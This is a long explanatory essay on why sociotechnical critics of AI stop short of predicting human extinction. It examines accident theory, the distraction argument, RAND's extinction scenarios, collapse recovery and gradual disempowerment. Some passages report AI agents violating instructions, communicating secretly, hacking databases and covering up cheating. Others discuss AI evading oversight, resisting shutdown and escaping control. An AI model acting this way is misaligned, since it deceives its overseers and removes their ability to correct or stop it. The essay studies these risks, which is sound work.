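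The astronomer Martin Rees signed the 2023 statement that those authors were criticising. He later explained, as Physics World reported, that he worried less about a superintelligent takeover than about dependence on big interconnected systems. He wrote that failures of power grids and the internet "can cascade into catastrophic societal breakdown". This is close to Perrow's theory, extended from one tightly coupled plant to many interdependent systems.

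Others accept the concern on political grounds. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the attention superintelligence receives when highly capable models already need governing. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* warns of a future that disenfranchises much of the public and undermines its security, whether or not the technology works well. The institute also carries a 2023 *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. Despite its title, the editorial warns that an arms race in military AI raises the risk of catastrophic conflict, which it calls "doomsday, perhaps, but not of the sort much discussed". In *Expert Comment*, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), who study data ethics and technology regulation at Oxford, argue that if companies say their technology endangers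 humanity, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is written from a different political position. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity.) Its two authors have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental catastrophe. They doubt that AI systems act on motives of their own, but they write that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

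### Which critics have a theory of systemic catastrophe?

| Critic | Field | Position on extinction | Theory of systemic catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Computer science | False; climate change is the existential risk | Plays no part in the reasons she gives |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Linguistics; research on data labour | False; Bender also objects to the framing | None in their essay, which lists separate harms |
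| Jack Stilgoe | STS | Badly posed, perhaps also false | His field studies such cases, but his quoted reason concerns power |
| Kroll and colleagues | Safety of AI systems | Badly posed | Yes: rush, suppressed bad news and misdirected incentives |
| Richards and colleagues | Computer science and neuroscience | Possible but extremely unlikely | In part: flawed AI in weapons systems |
| Martin Rees | Astronomy | Signed the extinction statement | Yes, in outline: cascading failures |

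Gebru and Bender come up most often, but they are poor examples of the puzzle. Neither bases a rejection of extinction claims on a theory of accidents, so their conclusions don't contradict their theories. Only Kroll and colleagues clearly fit the puzzle. Rees also expects disasters from interacting systems, but he signed the extinction warning. Six entries chosen for their prominence are weak evidence of a whole discipline's opinions, but they make it more likely that part of the apparent contradiction comes from combining different people's views.

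### The distraction argument

Although these critics differ in other ways, most make some form of the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, reconstructed this argument and two others from newspapers, blogs and interviews, and tested each premise. Their verdicts are worth checking with some care because one co-author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

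The critics argue that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. They conclude that such talk distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry and the growth in generative AI funding, which rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives in other industries, including tobacco, have long dominated policy debates, and they usually played down the dangers. Companies also respond to present harms when their brands are at stake. After Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate images, the chief executive called them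 unacceptable and the company took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. The blogger Erich Grunewald found in 2023 that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that ethics organisations still received funding.

On this basis they call the distraction claim largely unsupported, while conceding that some distraction is possible. Their evidence counts against the strongest version of the claim, that extinction talk crowds out everything else, but it shows only that attention to present harms did not collapse. Funding for ethics organisations could have grown every year and still been lower than it would have been without competition for money, and nobody in this debate has measured that difference.

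Richards and colleagues make a stronger version of the argument, because theirs does not depend on any company acting in bad faith. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, researchers can think about only so many problems, and money spent on one priority is not available for another. They compare the risk from AI to the risk from asteroids. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend relatively little on deflecting one because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing.

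They also describe how the two kinds of regulation could conflict. A government that feared an uncontrollable AI might restrict the open release of models and training data, which would make it harder to inspect AI systems or prevent monopolies. But they expect everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which guards against both kinds of danger. So whether concern about extinction sets back work on present harms may depend on the law. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such trade-offs are possible in principle but say little about them.

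Opinion polls give a partial test. Fortune (2026) reported that American opinion on data centres turned from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Around the time of Coxon's post, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. By then, warnings of extinction had been in the news for more than three years and had not stopped people from objecting to an immediate cost. The polls do not show whether people would have objected more without the warnings. An experiment could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to read either stories about extinction or other stories, then comparing their concerns.

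Even a well-designed experiment of that sort would measure only what people worry about after reading. People can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a foundation has limited money, and a parliamentary committee that spends a week on superintelligence has one week less for facial recognition. To find out whether extinction talk changes funding or legislation, researchers would need to compare budgets, committee time and the texts of bills, and estimate what would have happened without it.

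Politics has also changed since Swoboda and colleagues collected their examples. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of members of parliament that controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. A head of government has thus made future loss of control a leading concern, which gives the distraction argument more support than it had in 2024. But the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he also told the committee about a present harm, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that used AI tools and forced it to take some services offline.

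The claim that talk of extinction serves AI companies has mixed support. Gebru can point to executives who describe their products as superpowerful and then offer to regulate themselves, and Hanna and Bender cite the "toothless" voluntary commitments of 2023. But Sanders responded to the same kind of warning by demanding a ban, which no AI company would want.

### The argument from human frailty

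Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a second argument, that AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as careless design, overconfident use and self-interested regulation. On this view, reducing those failings would reduce the risk and is worthwhile anyway, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of their sources, blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

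Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks would shrink if people designed, used and regulated AI better. They don't think this justifies neglecting extreme scenarios, because someone may have to study those scenarios to discover which human failings matter most. They also doubt that human failings are behind every case. For example, researchers who have never met might each publish something harmless that is dangerous in combination. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if every possible cause counts as a human failing, then advising people to reduce human failings amounts to advising them to prevent whatever causes disasters.

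The example of the unconnected researchers is itself a systemic catastrophe, which is a problem for sociotechnical critics. Anyone who agrees with Perrow that some accidents are inevitable can't also believe that better individual behaviour would be enough to make AI safe. The argument still holds if "frailty" includes badly structured organisations and markets, as Swoboda and colleagues allow with their category of collective frailty. But then the remedy might be to slow or abandon a technology, as Perrow recommended for nuclear power, which is very different from the reassuring conclusion.

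### Checkpoints for intervention

The third argument is that people would have many chances to stop a superintelligence, even if one appeared one day with goals that conflict with human ones. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice such a machine and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

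Richards and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument. They say that AI depends on people for energy, chips, mining and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which would take a long time to build, and people could reconsider at every major step. People could also reconsider before giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction.

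Swoboda and colleagues reply that checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence are unreliable. By definition, it would plan and persuade far better than people do. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this is plausible if such a system is possible, which some critics doubt. The reply is weaker on physical dependence, because even an AI with money and influence would need people or machines to mine metal. Until robots could do that work, an AI that killed everyone would also cut off its own supplies.

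But humans could permanently lose control to AI without going extinct. An AI that needed human labour could keep people alive and still control them, just as farmers control the crops they depend on. Swoboda and colleagues miss this possibility because they define existential risk as the risk of extinction. Richards and his co-authors are also arguing about extinction, so their point about dependence, even if correct, does not rule out a permanent loss of control.

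The remaining checkpoint is the decision whether to build such a system at all, which Swoboda and colleagues consider the most promising. For it to work, people must recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree to stop. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that either will happen, because researchers find it hard to predict the abilities of new models or explain how they work, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

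Events in 2026 illustrate both difficulties. Breakthrough Journal reports that AI agents in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, violated instructions, communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Some commentators on such reports see independent forms of intelligence that threaten humanity, and others see overhyped business software with poor security. People who disagree that much about what has already happened may not agree that they have reached a checkpoint. Governments also disagree about what to do at one. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI in November 2027, while Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

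## Why do theories of accidents stop below extinction?

A theory that accidents are inevitable concerns how often they happen, not how many people each one kills. To illustrate the difference, suppose 1,000 separate risky systems around the world each have a 1 per cent chance of a major accident in any given year. The chance that all of them get through the year safely is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004 per cent. At least one major accident is therefore almost certain, and there would be ten a year on average.

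For one of these accidents to cause extinction, the harm would have to spread around the world, kill nearly everyone and leave the few survivors unable to recover. If each of these three steps has a 1 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three is one in a million per accident. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is one in a thousand. Two people who agree about how often accidents happen could therefore still differ by a factor of a thousand about the chance of extinction.

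Multiplying together how often each of the three steps happens in general can greatly understate the chance of extinction if the steps tend to occur together. Suppose 99 accidents in every 100 stay local, while the hundredth spreads everywhere, kills almost everyone and prevents recovery. Each step happens in 1 per cent of accidents, so multiplying the three rates gives a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per accident. But the steps always happen together in this example, so the actual chance is one in a hundred, ten thousand times as high.

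| Invented assumption | Chance of extinction per accident | Per year, at about ten accidents a year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step has a 1% chance of following the last | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 0.1% |
| Each step has a 10% chance of following the last | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 | About 63% |
| One accident in 100 goes all the way; the rest stay local | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10 | Over 99.99% |

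A shared cause could link the steps in this way. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same AI model, one flaw could disable them all at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists shared models among the reasons failures might not stay isolated. Global coupling would have a similar effect, because a failure that spread quickly between countries would also reach the places that might otherwise have sent food and engineers, making recovery harder. An agent that pursued survivors would raise every factor. The gas at Bhopal drifted with the wind, but an agent that wanted everyone dead could search for the people it had missed.

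Sienicki and Sienicki recommend the same caution without putting numbers on it. They describe a chain from a hazardous use of AI, through worldwide spread and failed intervention, to a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. Each link needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can cause serious harm supports only the first part. They treat gradual disempowerment as a separate chain. It does not require any deaths, so the three-step calculation does not apply, just as it does not apply to Kasirzadeh's accumulative account.

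Sociotechnical critics therefore have a good reason not to infer extinction from the inevitability of accidents. But this reasoning does not show that extinction is unlikely, because accident theories do not give probabilities for the steps between an accident and extinction.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of those later steps. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that forecasts of AI extinction were much use to policymakers. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because human beings are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute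 it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

The team considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched every one, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

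Pandemics worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But they judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100 per cent lethal, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which the AI would have to reach in some other way.

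Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. By one calculation, a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, could make all of Earth uninhabitable for humans.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusions, which vary in confidence. The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether extinction from pathogens was likely, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". They called deliberate heating of the planet "a true extinction threat" and said it might refute their hypothesis, but admitted that it was unclear what AI would contribute.

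To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and be able to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". If he is right, accident theorists are correct to stop below extinction, at least for these three scenarios, because nobody in Perrow's accidents intends to kill everyone.

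Yet Vermeer also considers it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". The accident would then happen earlier, at the company that trained and released the system, and the AI would kill people deliberately. Theories about rushed work and ignored warnings apply well to the accident, but they can't show whether the killing is possible. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. It added that some AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Even with better software, an AI would still need a way to keep running without the people who maintain it.

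The RAND team acknowledged that an adversary could combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons on population centres that had survived a pandemic, and that a small surviving population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. The study is also limited because three people failed to find a workable nuclear scenario, which is weaker evidence than showing that none exists.

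Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI that had already taken control of the world would not need an exotic weapon. It could order one group of people to kill another, as has happened in many genocides, and it would have billions of years to finish. But the AI would first have to take control, which would require much the same power over people and physical systems that RAND listed. The objection still identifies a gap in RAND's analysis, which considered only extinction and left out a permanent loss of control that people survive.

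### Would the survivors die out?

Vermeer's result depends heavily on the estimate that a few thousand people could revive the species, which makes the last step from catastrophe to extinction very hard. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez examined that step in more detail. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water and power, for more than six months, and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

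Rodriguez considered extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if half the population died but roads and buildings survived. She still considered it very unlikely if 90 per cent died and the survivors faced ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter. She thought it fairly unlikely even if 99.99 per cent died. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, but she described the analysis as a first step.

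Part of her reasoning is that leftover food would give survivors time to learn to produce their own. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expected at least a tenth of them to be able to carry on. She also found contrary evidence in the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 fit, well-supplied explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. People from modern cities might be just as helpless without their usual supplies.

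Rodriguez also calculated the risk of extinction for 8 million survivors living in separate groups. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be only about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, it would rise to 45 per cent, though she did not believe groups that large would face such bad odds. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warned that it understates the danger if they are not.

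That assumption connects her work to Perrow's. Tight coupling helps a failure to spread, but a collapse breaks many of the connections along which failures travel. Small bands scattered across the continents, without trade or a shared power grid, would be very loosely coupled, and a drought that destroyed one band would not harm most of the others. So tight coupling makes a global collapse more likely but does little to turn that collapse into extinction. A lasting change in the climate, or an agent that hunted the survivors, could still affect every group at once.

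Survivors might also live on without ever rebuilding. Rodriguez left this possibility out of her first analysis, but in a second post she considered whether a collapse could lead to indefinite technological stagnation and eventually to extinction. *How long until recovery after collapse* divides recovery into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming, then to pre-industrial society, and then to industry. Its estimates of how long each stage would take are very rough. The evidence that people would survive a collapse is therefore better than the evidence that they would rebuild.

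### The virus and the bomb

In RAND's three scenarios, a virus, a bomb or a gas kills people. Benthall based an argument on this point in September 2026. He treats risk as a product, R = H × E × V, where H is the hazard, E is the exposure (the value of what people could lose) and V is its vulnerability to the hazard. If an AI system helps someone design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus, and if AI agents set off nuclear weapons, it is the weapons. He finds it strange that warnings of extinction make people worry about AI when they could worry about neglected epidemiology or nuclear disarmament. Whether anyone could make such a virus is a scientific question, and as far as he knows, AI safety researchers have not verified an answer.

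Benthall also asks how much difference AI would make. If a virus of this kind is possible, somebody might invent it later without AI. Anyone who takes the danger seriously should therefore want public health institutions and liability rules that apply to every possible inventor. Vermeer similarly recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics.

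These are good reasons to strengthen defences against viruses and bombs, but weaker reasons to worry less about AI. Faulty wiring is dangerous even though the fire it starts is the direct hazard. In Benthall's own formula, AI could raise the risk by making the hazard more likely or more severe, or by leaving people more vulnerable to it. The delay between t and t + 1 could also decide the outcome if it gave scientists time to develop a vaccine.

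Some evidence suggests that AI does have such effects. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined attacker can manage difficult laboratory work, but making a bomb is very different from making a pathogen that could kill everyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* goes further and describes AI as already changing how global risks "emerge, spread, and interact". The federation drew on meetings it held with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on the issue.

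The evidence on war is more reassuring. Other researchers at RAND considered how AI might cause a major conflict and concluded that it was unlikely to trigger one directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, and nuclear deterrence and human oversight still restrain them. AI may therefore make one hazard much worse and another only slightly worse. That supports Benthall's demand for precision, but not his view that the threats have little to do with AI as such.

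Benthall recognises that his argument does not fit the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fear that AI itself would be the hazard and would dominate humanity. Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wonders what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall replies that the history of how people have dominated one another, including by technical means, would be a better guide to this danger than tests of language models. He would also study AI's supply chains, its running costs and how easily people could sabotage it. Sociotechnical scholars are well equipped for that research, but to do it they would have to treat loss of control as a serious question.

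### The limits of past cases

The explanation so far has been that theories of accidents do not logically imply extinction. The scale ceiling is an explanation about method. It implies that critics would stop at about the same point whatever the real danger was, because their methods could take them no further. Perrow had the records of Three Mile Island and Vaughan had those of Challenger, but nobody would be left to write a case study of human extinction. Researchers who rely only on disasters they can reconstruct will therefore never describe it.

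Academic norms may further limit how severe an outcome scholars are willing to predict. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared climate scientists' predictions with what happened later, focusing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC had predicted that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had simulated. Some predictions overestimated change, such as the temperature forecast in the IPCC's first report, but underestimates were more common in the cases they examined, a tendency they called "erring on the side of least drama".

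Their interviews and historical cases suggest how it develops. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a large hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The Washington Times accused people at NASA of trying to create panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, later suggested that some IPCC scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures they published.

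The West Antarctic ice sheet is a closer parallel to AI. While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, observers found that parts of the sheet were changing much faster than models had indicated. The IPCC had no reliable way to calculate how the flow of ice would change, so it left future changes in flow out of its figures. Its published range for sea-level rise by 2100 was 0.18 to 0.59 metres, while some individual scientists soon afterwards gave estimates of up to two metres. The report explained the omission, but readers who looked only at the range could not tell that the effect had been left out rather than judged to be zero. Leaving loss of control out of an assessment of AI because nobody can model it risks the same misreading.

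Brysse and colleagues doubt that political pressure is the whole explanation. Many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, although no industry had anything to lose from it. Scientists value restraint, and standard statistical tests are designed to limit false positives more strictly than missed effects. Such caution does little harm in a debate about dinosaurs, but when people have to decide whether to prepare for a danger, missing it may do more harm than a false alarm.

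This evidence gives the scale ceiling only limited support. The predictions were few, and the IPCC underestimated the rate of sea level rise by less than a factor of two, which is tiny compared with the difference between an industrial accident and extinction. Climate scientists could also check their predictions against measurements, which nobody can yet do for the existential risk from AI. Restraint also describes the most prominent AI critics poorly. Scientific norms permit confident disbelief, but a merely cautious scholar would be more likely to call the evidence insufficient than to call the danger a fantasy.

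### Thinking about the worst case

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, argues that students of disaster should think on a larger scale. His examples in *Worst Cases* (Clarke, 2005) include an outbreak of bird flu that kills more than fifty million people and an asteroid that ends life as we know it. He also argues that modern societies create the potential for worse disasters by concentrating people and making systems depend on one another. This is close to Perrow's idea of coupling, but Clarke applies it to disasters of global importance.

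In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, Clarke distinguishes two ways of thinking about disasters. Probabilistic thinking is about how likely a disaster is, and possibilistic thinking is about what would happen if it occurred. Air passengers do both, since they board because crashes are very rare but also know what serious trouble at thirty thousand feet would mean. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke adds that there is no meaningful distribution of large disasters from which to calculate probabilities. On this view, being unable to calculate the probability of extinction from AI is not in itself a reason to ignore the consequences.

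Clarke also compares worst-case thinking to buying life insurance, but this example works less well. Insurers can calculate a fair price because they have long records of how many people of a given age die each year. Nobody has such records for AI. Without them, possibilistic thinking can justify too much, because almost any disaster is possible and governments can't prepare for all of them.

Clarke is aware of the problem. He offers possibilistic thinking as a complement to probability, and one chapter of his book explains how to tell a good "what if" from a bad one. His best example is the flooding of New Orleans, which he had described before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. Engineers already knew how to keep the water out, and researchers could say how many residents would stay and what help they would need. A comparable scenario for AI would have to specify what the system controlled,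 why people failed to stop it and why they could not recover afterwards. RAND's study attempted something like this for extinction, and a sociologist could do the same for the organisations involved.

### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons and climate change

Scholars who use sociotechnical methods have considered very large disasters in other fields, so the methods themselves do not impose a fixed ceiling. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear weapons, and Sagan used the sociology of accidents to study how the American arsenal might start a war by mistake. Brysse and Oreskes both worked in science studies, and they and their colleagues discussed a disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet that could raise sea level by three to six metres over centuries or millennia. None of these writers had a past case of the disaster that concerned them. They described harm to whole civilisations, which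 is far worse than the loss of a plant or a spacecraft but less than extinction, since RAND would expect survivors even after a nuclear war.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, goes further in *Goliath's Curse*, his study of how past societies collapsed. He found that ordinary people often fared better afterwards than the richest did. In a passage from the book reprinted in *Thought for today* (Bacchus, 2026), he writes that collapse was usually temporary, but that in future it "threatens to be permanent". He draws this conclusion even though his past cases cannot confirm it, since none of those societies spanned the globe.

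Kemp's explanation of the danger would be familiar to many AI critics. In an interview, *'Self-termination is most likely'*, he blamed nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on a few secretive, wealthy and powerful groups that compete for profit, including big technology companies, rather than on human nature. Kemp chose to work at a centre for existential risk, so he may not be typical of people who study collapse. But his example shows that one can blame institutions for AI's dangers and still expect humanity to destroy itself.

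Scholars of nuclear weapons and climate change can also use estimates of a disaster's size from other sciences. Warheads can be counted, and physicists can calculate what they would do to a city. Climate researchers estimate that frozen soils contain 1,672 gigatons of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere. A sociologist can accept such figures and ask how governments and companies might fail to contain the danger. The equivalent for AI would be a measure of what future systems will be able to do, and much of the evidence comes from forecasters and the companies building the systems. Sociotechnical critics would have to rely on these people to describe an AI disaster on the largest scale, but many critics reject their authority. The scale ceiling helps explain why critics need outside estimates, but not why they accept them from physicists and climate scientists and refuse them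 from people who work on AI.

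## Can a sociotechnical theory reach an existential conclusion without autonomous agents?

Some scholars reach an existential conclusion from the idea that ordinary institutions cause disasters, without supposing that any machine wants to harm people. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018), an early attempt, argued that research on existential risk concentrated on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly and neglected slower routes to the same end.

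Liu and colleagues broke risk down into hazard, vulnerability and exposure, as Benthall later did. Benthall focused on the hazard, while they focused on the society it would hit, writing that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." They argued that a minor shock could bring down a society if it were fragile enough, so an existential catastrophe would not require an event large enough to end humanity by itself.

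The listed vulnerabilities include normal accidents, the world's dependence on a few staple crops, and security flaws in widely used computer chips. Many result from neglect, but people keep some on purpose. For example, an intelligence service may find a flaw in critical software and leave it open so that it can attack a rival later.

The paper makes a good case for studying weaknesses as well as threats. But humanity survived all the past collapses it cites, and none of its examples shows a minor shock leading all the way to an irreversible loss.

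### Many small harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, tries to describe such a route for AI. She calls the usual picture "decisive" because a single abrupt event settles humanity's fate, as when a superintelligence told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources. In her "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until an event triggers an irreversible collapse.

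Her method is systems analysis, which treats the world as a set of connected parts and traces how problems spread between them. A disturbance that starts in one part, perhaps from a software bug, can combine with problems in other parts or feed back on itself. Past a certain threshold, the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. The flash crash of 2010 began in much this way, but a trading halt stopped it in time.

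In the decisive picture, one AI system affects everything, while in the accumulative picture, many AI systems each affect one area, such as the media or the markets, and the damage combines. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative picture with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. The letters of MISTER stand for the harms that have built up by then.

| Harm | The situation in 2040 | What society has lost |
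|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Deepfakes and personalised propaganda swamp public debate | Agreement on basic facts |
| Insecurity | Criminals hijack household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design pathogens with AI | Reliable infrastructure |
| Surveillance and erosion of Trust | Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves | Confidence in government |
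| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs | Income and international cooperation |
| Rights infringement | AI systems profile people and single them out for scrutiny | Freedom to object |

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people distrust one another too much to restore order. Errors in AI systems that were previously tolerable spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

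Someone or something must have planned the attack in this scenario, and Kasirzadeh does not say who or what. But her theory does not depend on an attacker, because a severe accident could also trigger the collapse if society was already weak enough.

The early links are the most believable. Power failures have cascaded through grids, and automated traders have triggered one another. The last link is much weaker. Kasirzadeh explains why help would be slow to arrive, but gives no reason why the survivors could not rebuild over the following decades or centuries. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 showed. Interconnection would explain why a collapse reached every country, but not why it was permanent. The pandemic disrupted economies all over the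 world without destroying them.

The harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario are mostly ones that AI ethics researchers already study. She quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that Timnit Gebru's worries, unlike his, are not "existentially serious", and argues against separating the two kinds of risk so sharply. A critic who accepts all these harms would need three more premises to reach her conclusion: that the harms make one another worse, that they accumulate faster than society can repair itself, and that the resulting collapse would be irreversible. Most sociotechnical critics could easily accept the first. Kasirzadeh does not establish the other two, and she calls for computer simulations to test her hypothesis further.

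### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach an existential conclusion without any collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The reason they consider more important, and easier to overlook, is that these institutions cannot function without people. A government that let its whole workforce starve would soon have no tax revenue and no army. If AI could do the work instead, this pressure to serve people would disappear, even if nobody wanted it to.

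Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Someone can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better at nearly all work. Companies that insist on human staff would then lose business to those that don't, and income would no longer go mainly to workers. People might still live well on dividends or government payments while having less and less say over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

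The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep an ideology going without human believers, which would weaken this limit on the harm it could do. As an early sign, Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models now adopt the same personality with little prompting. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the harm so far has been small.

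States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on AI profits to today's "rentier states", which live largely on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. The comparison supports their claim that a state's dependence on its citizens matters. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a state's history matters too. But even the richest oil state still needs people to run its police and army, so the comparison may understate what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

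Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions might not correct one another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, and the danger would move from the economy to the government. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

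None of this requires an AI to seek power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational for whoever makes them. This resembles the organisational failures that Perrow and Vaughan studied.

But the argument does require AI capable enough to replace a tax base or an army. Anyone who doubts that AI will be able to do nearly all human work can reject the argument, even if they agree with its account of institutions. Several of its proponents work in AI research or forecasting, so their paper shows that one can extend sociotechnical reasoning this far, but not that sociotechnical critics are inclined to do so. Kasirzadeh is closer to being such a critic, since she has also written about injustice in generative AI.

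### The missing resistance

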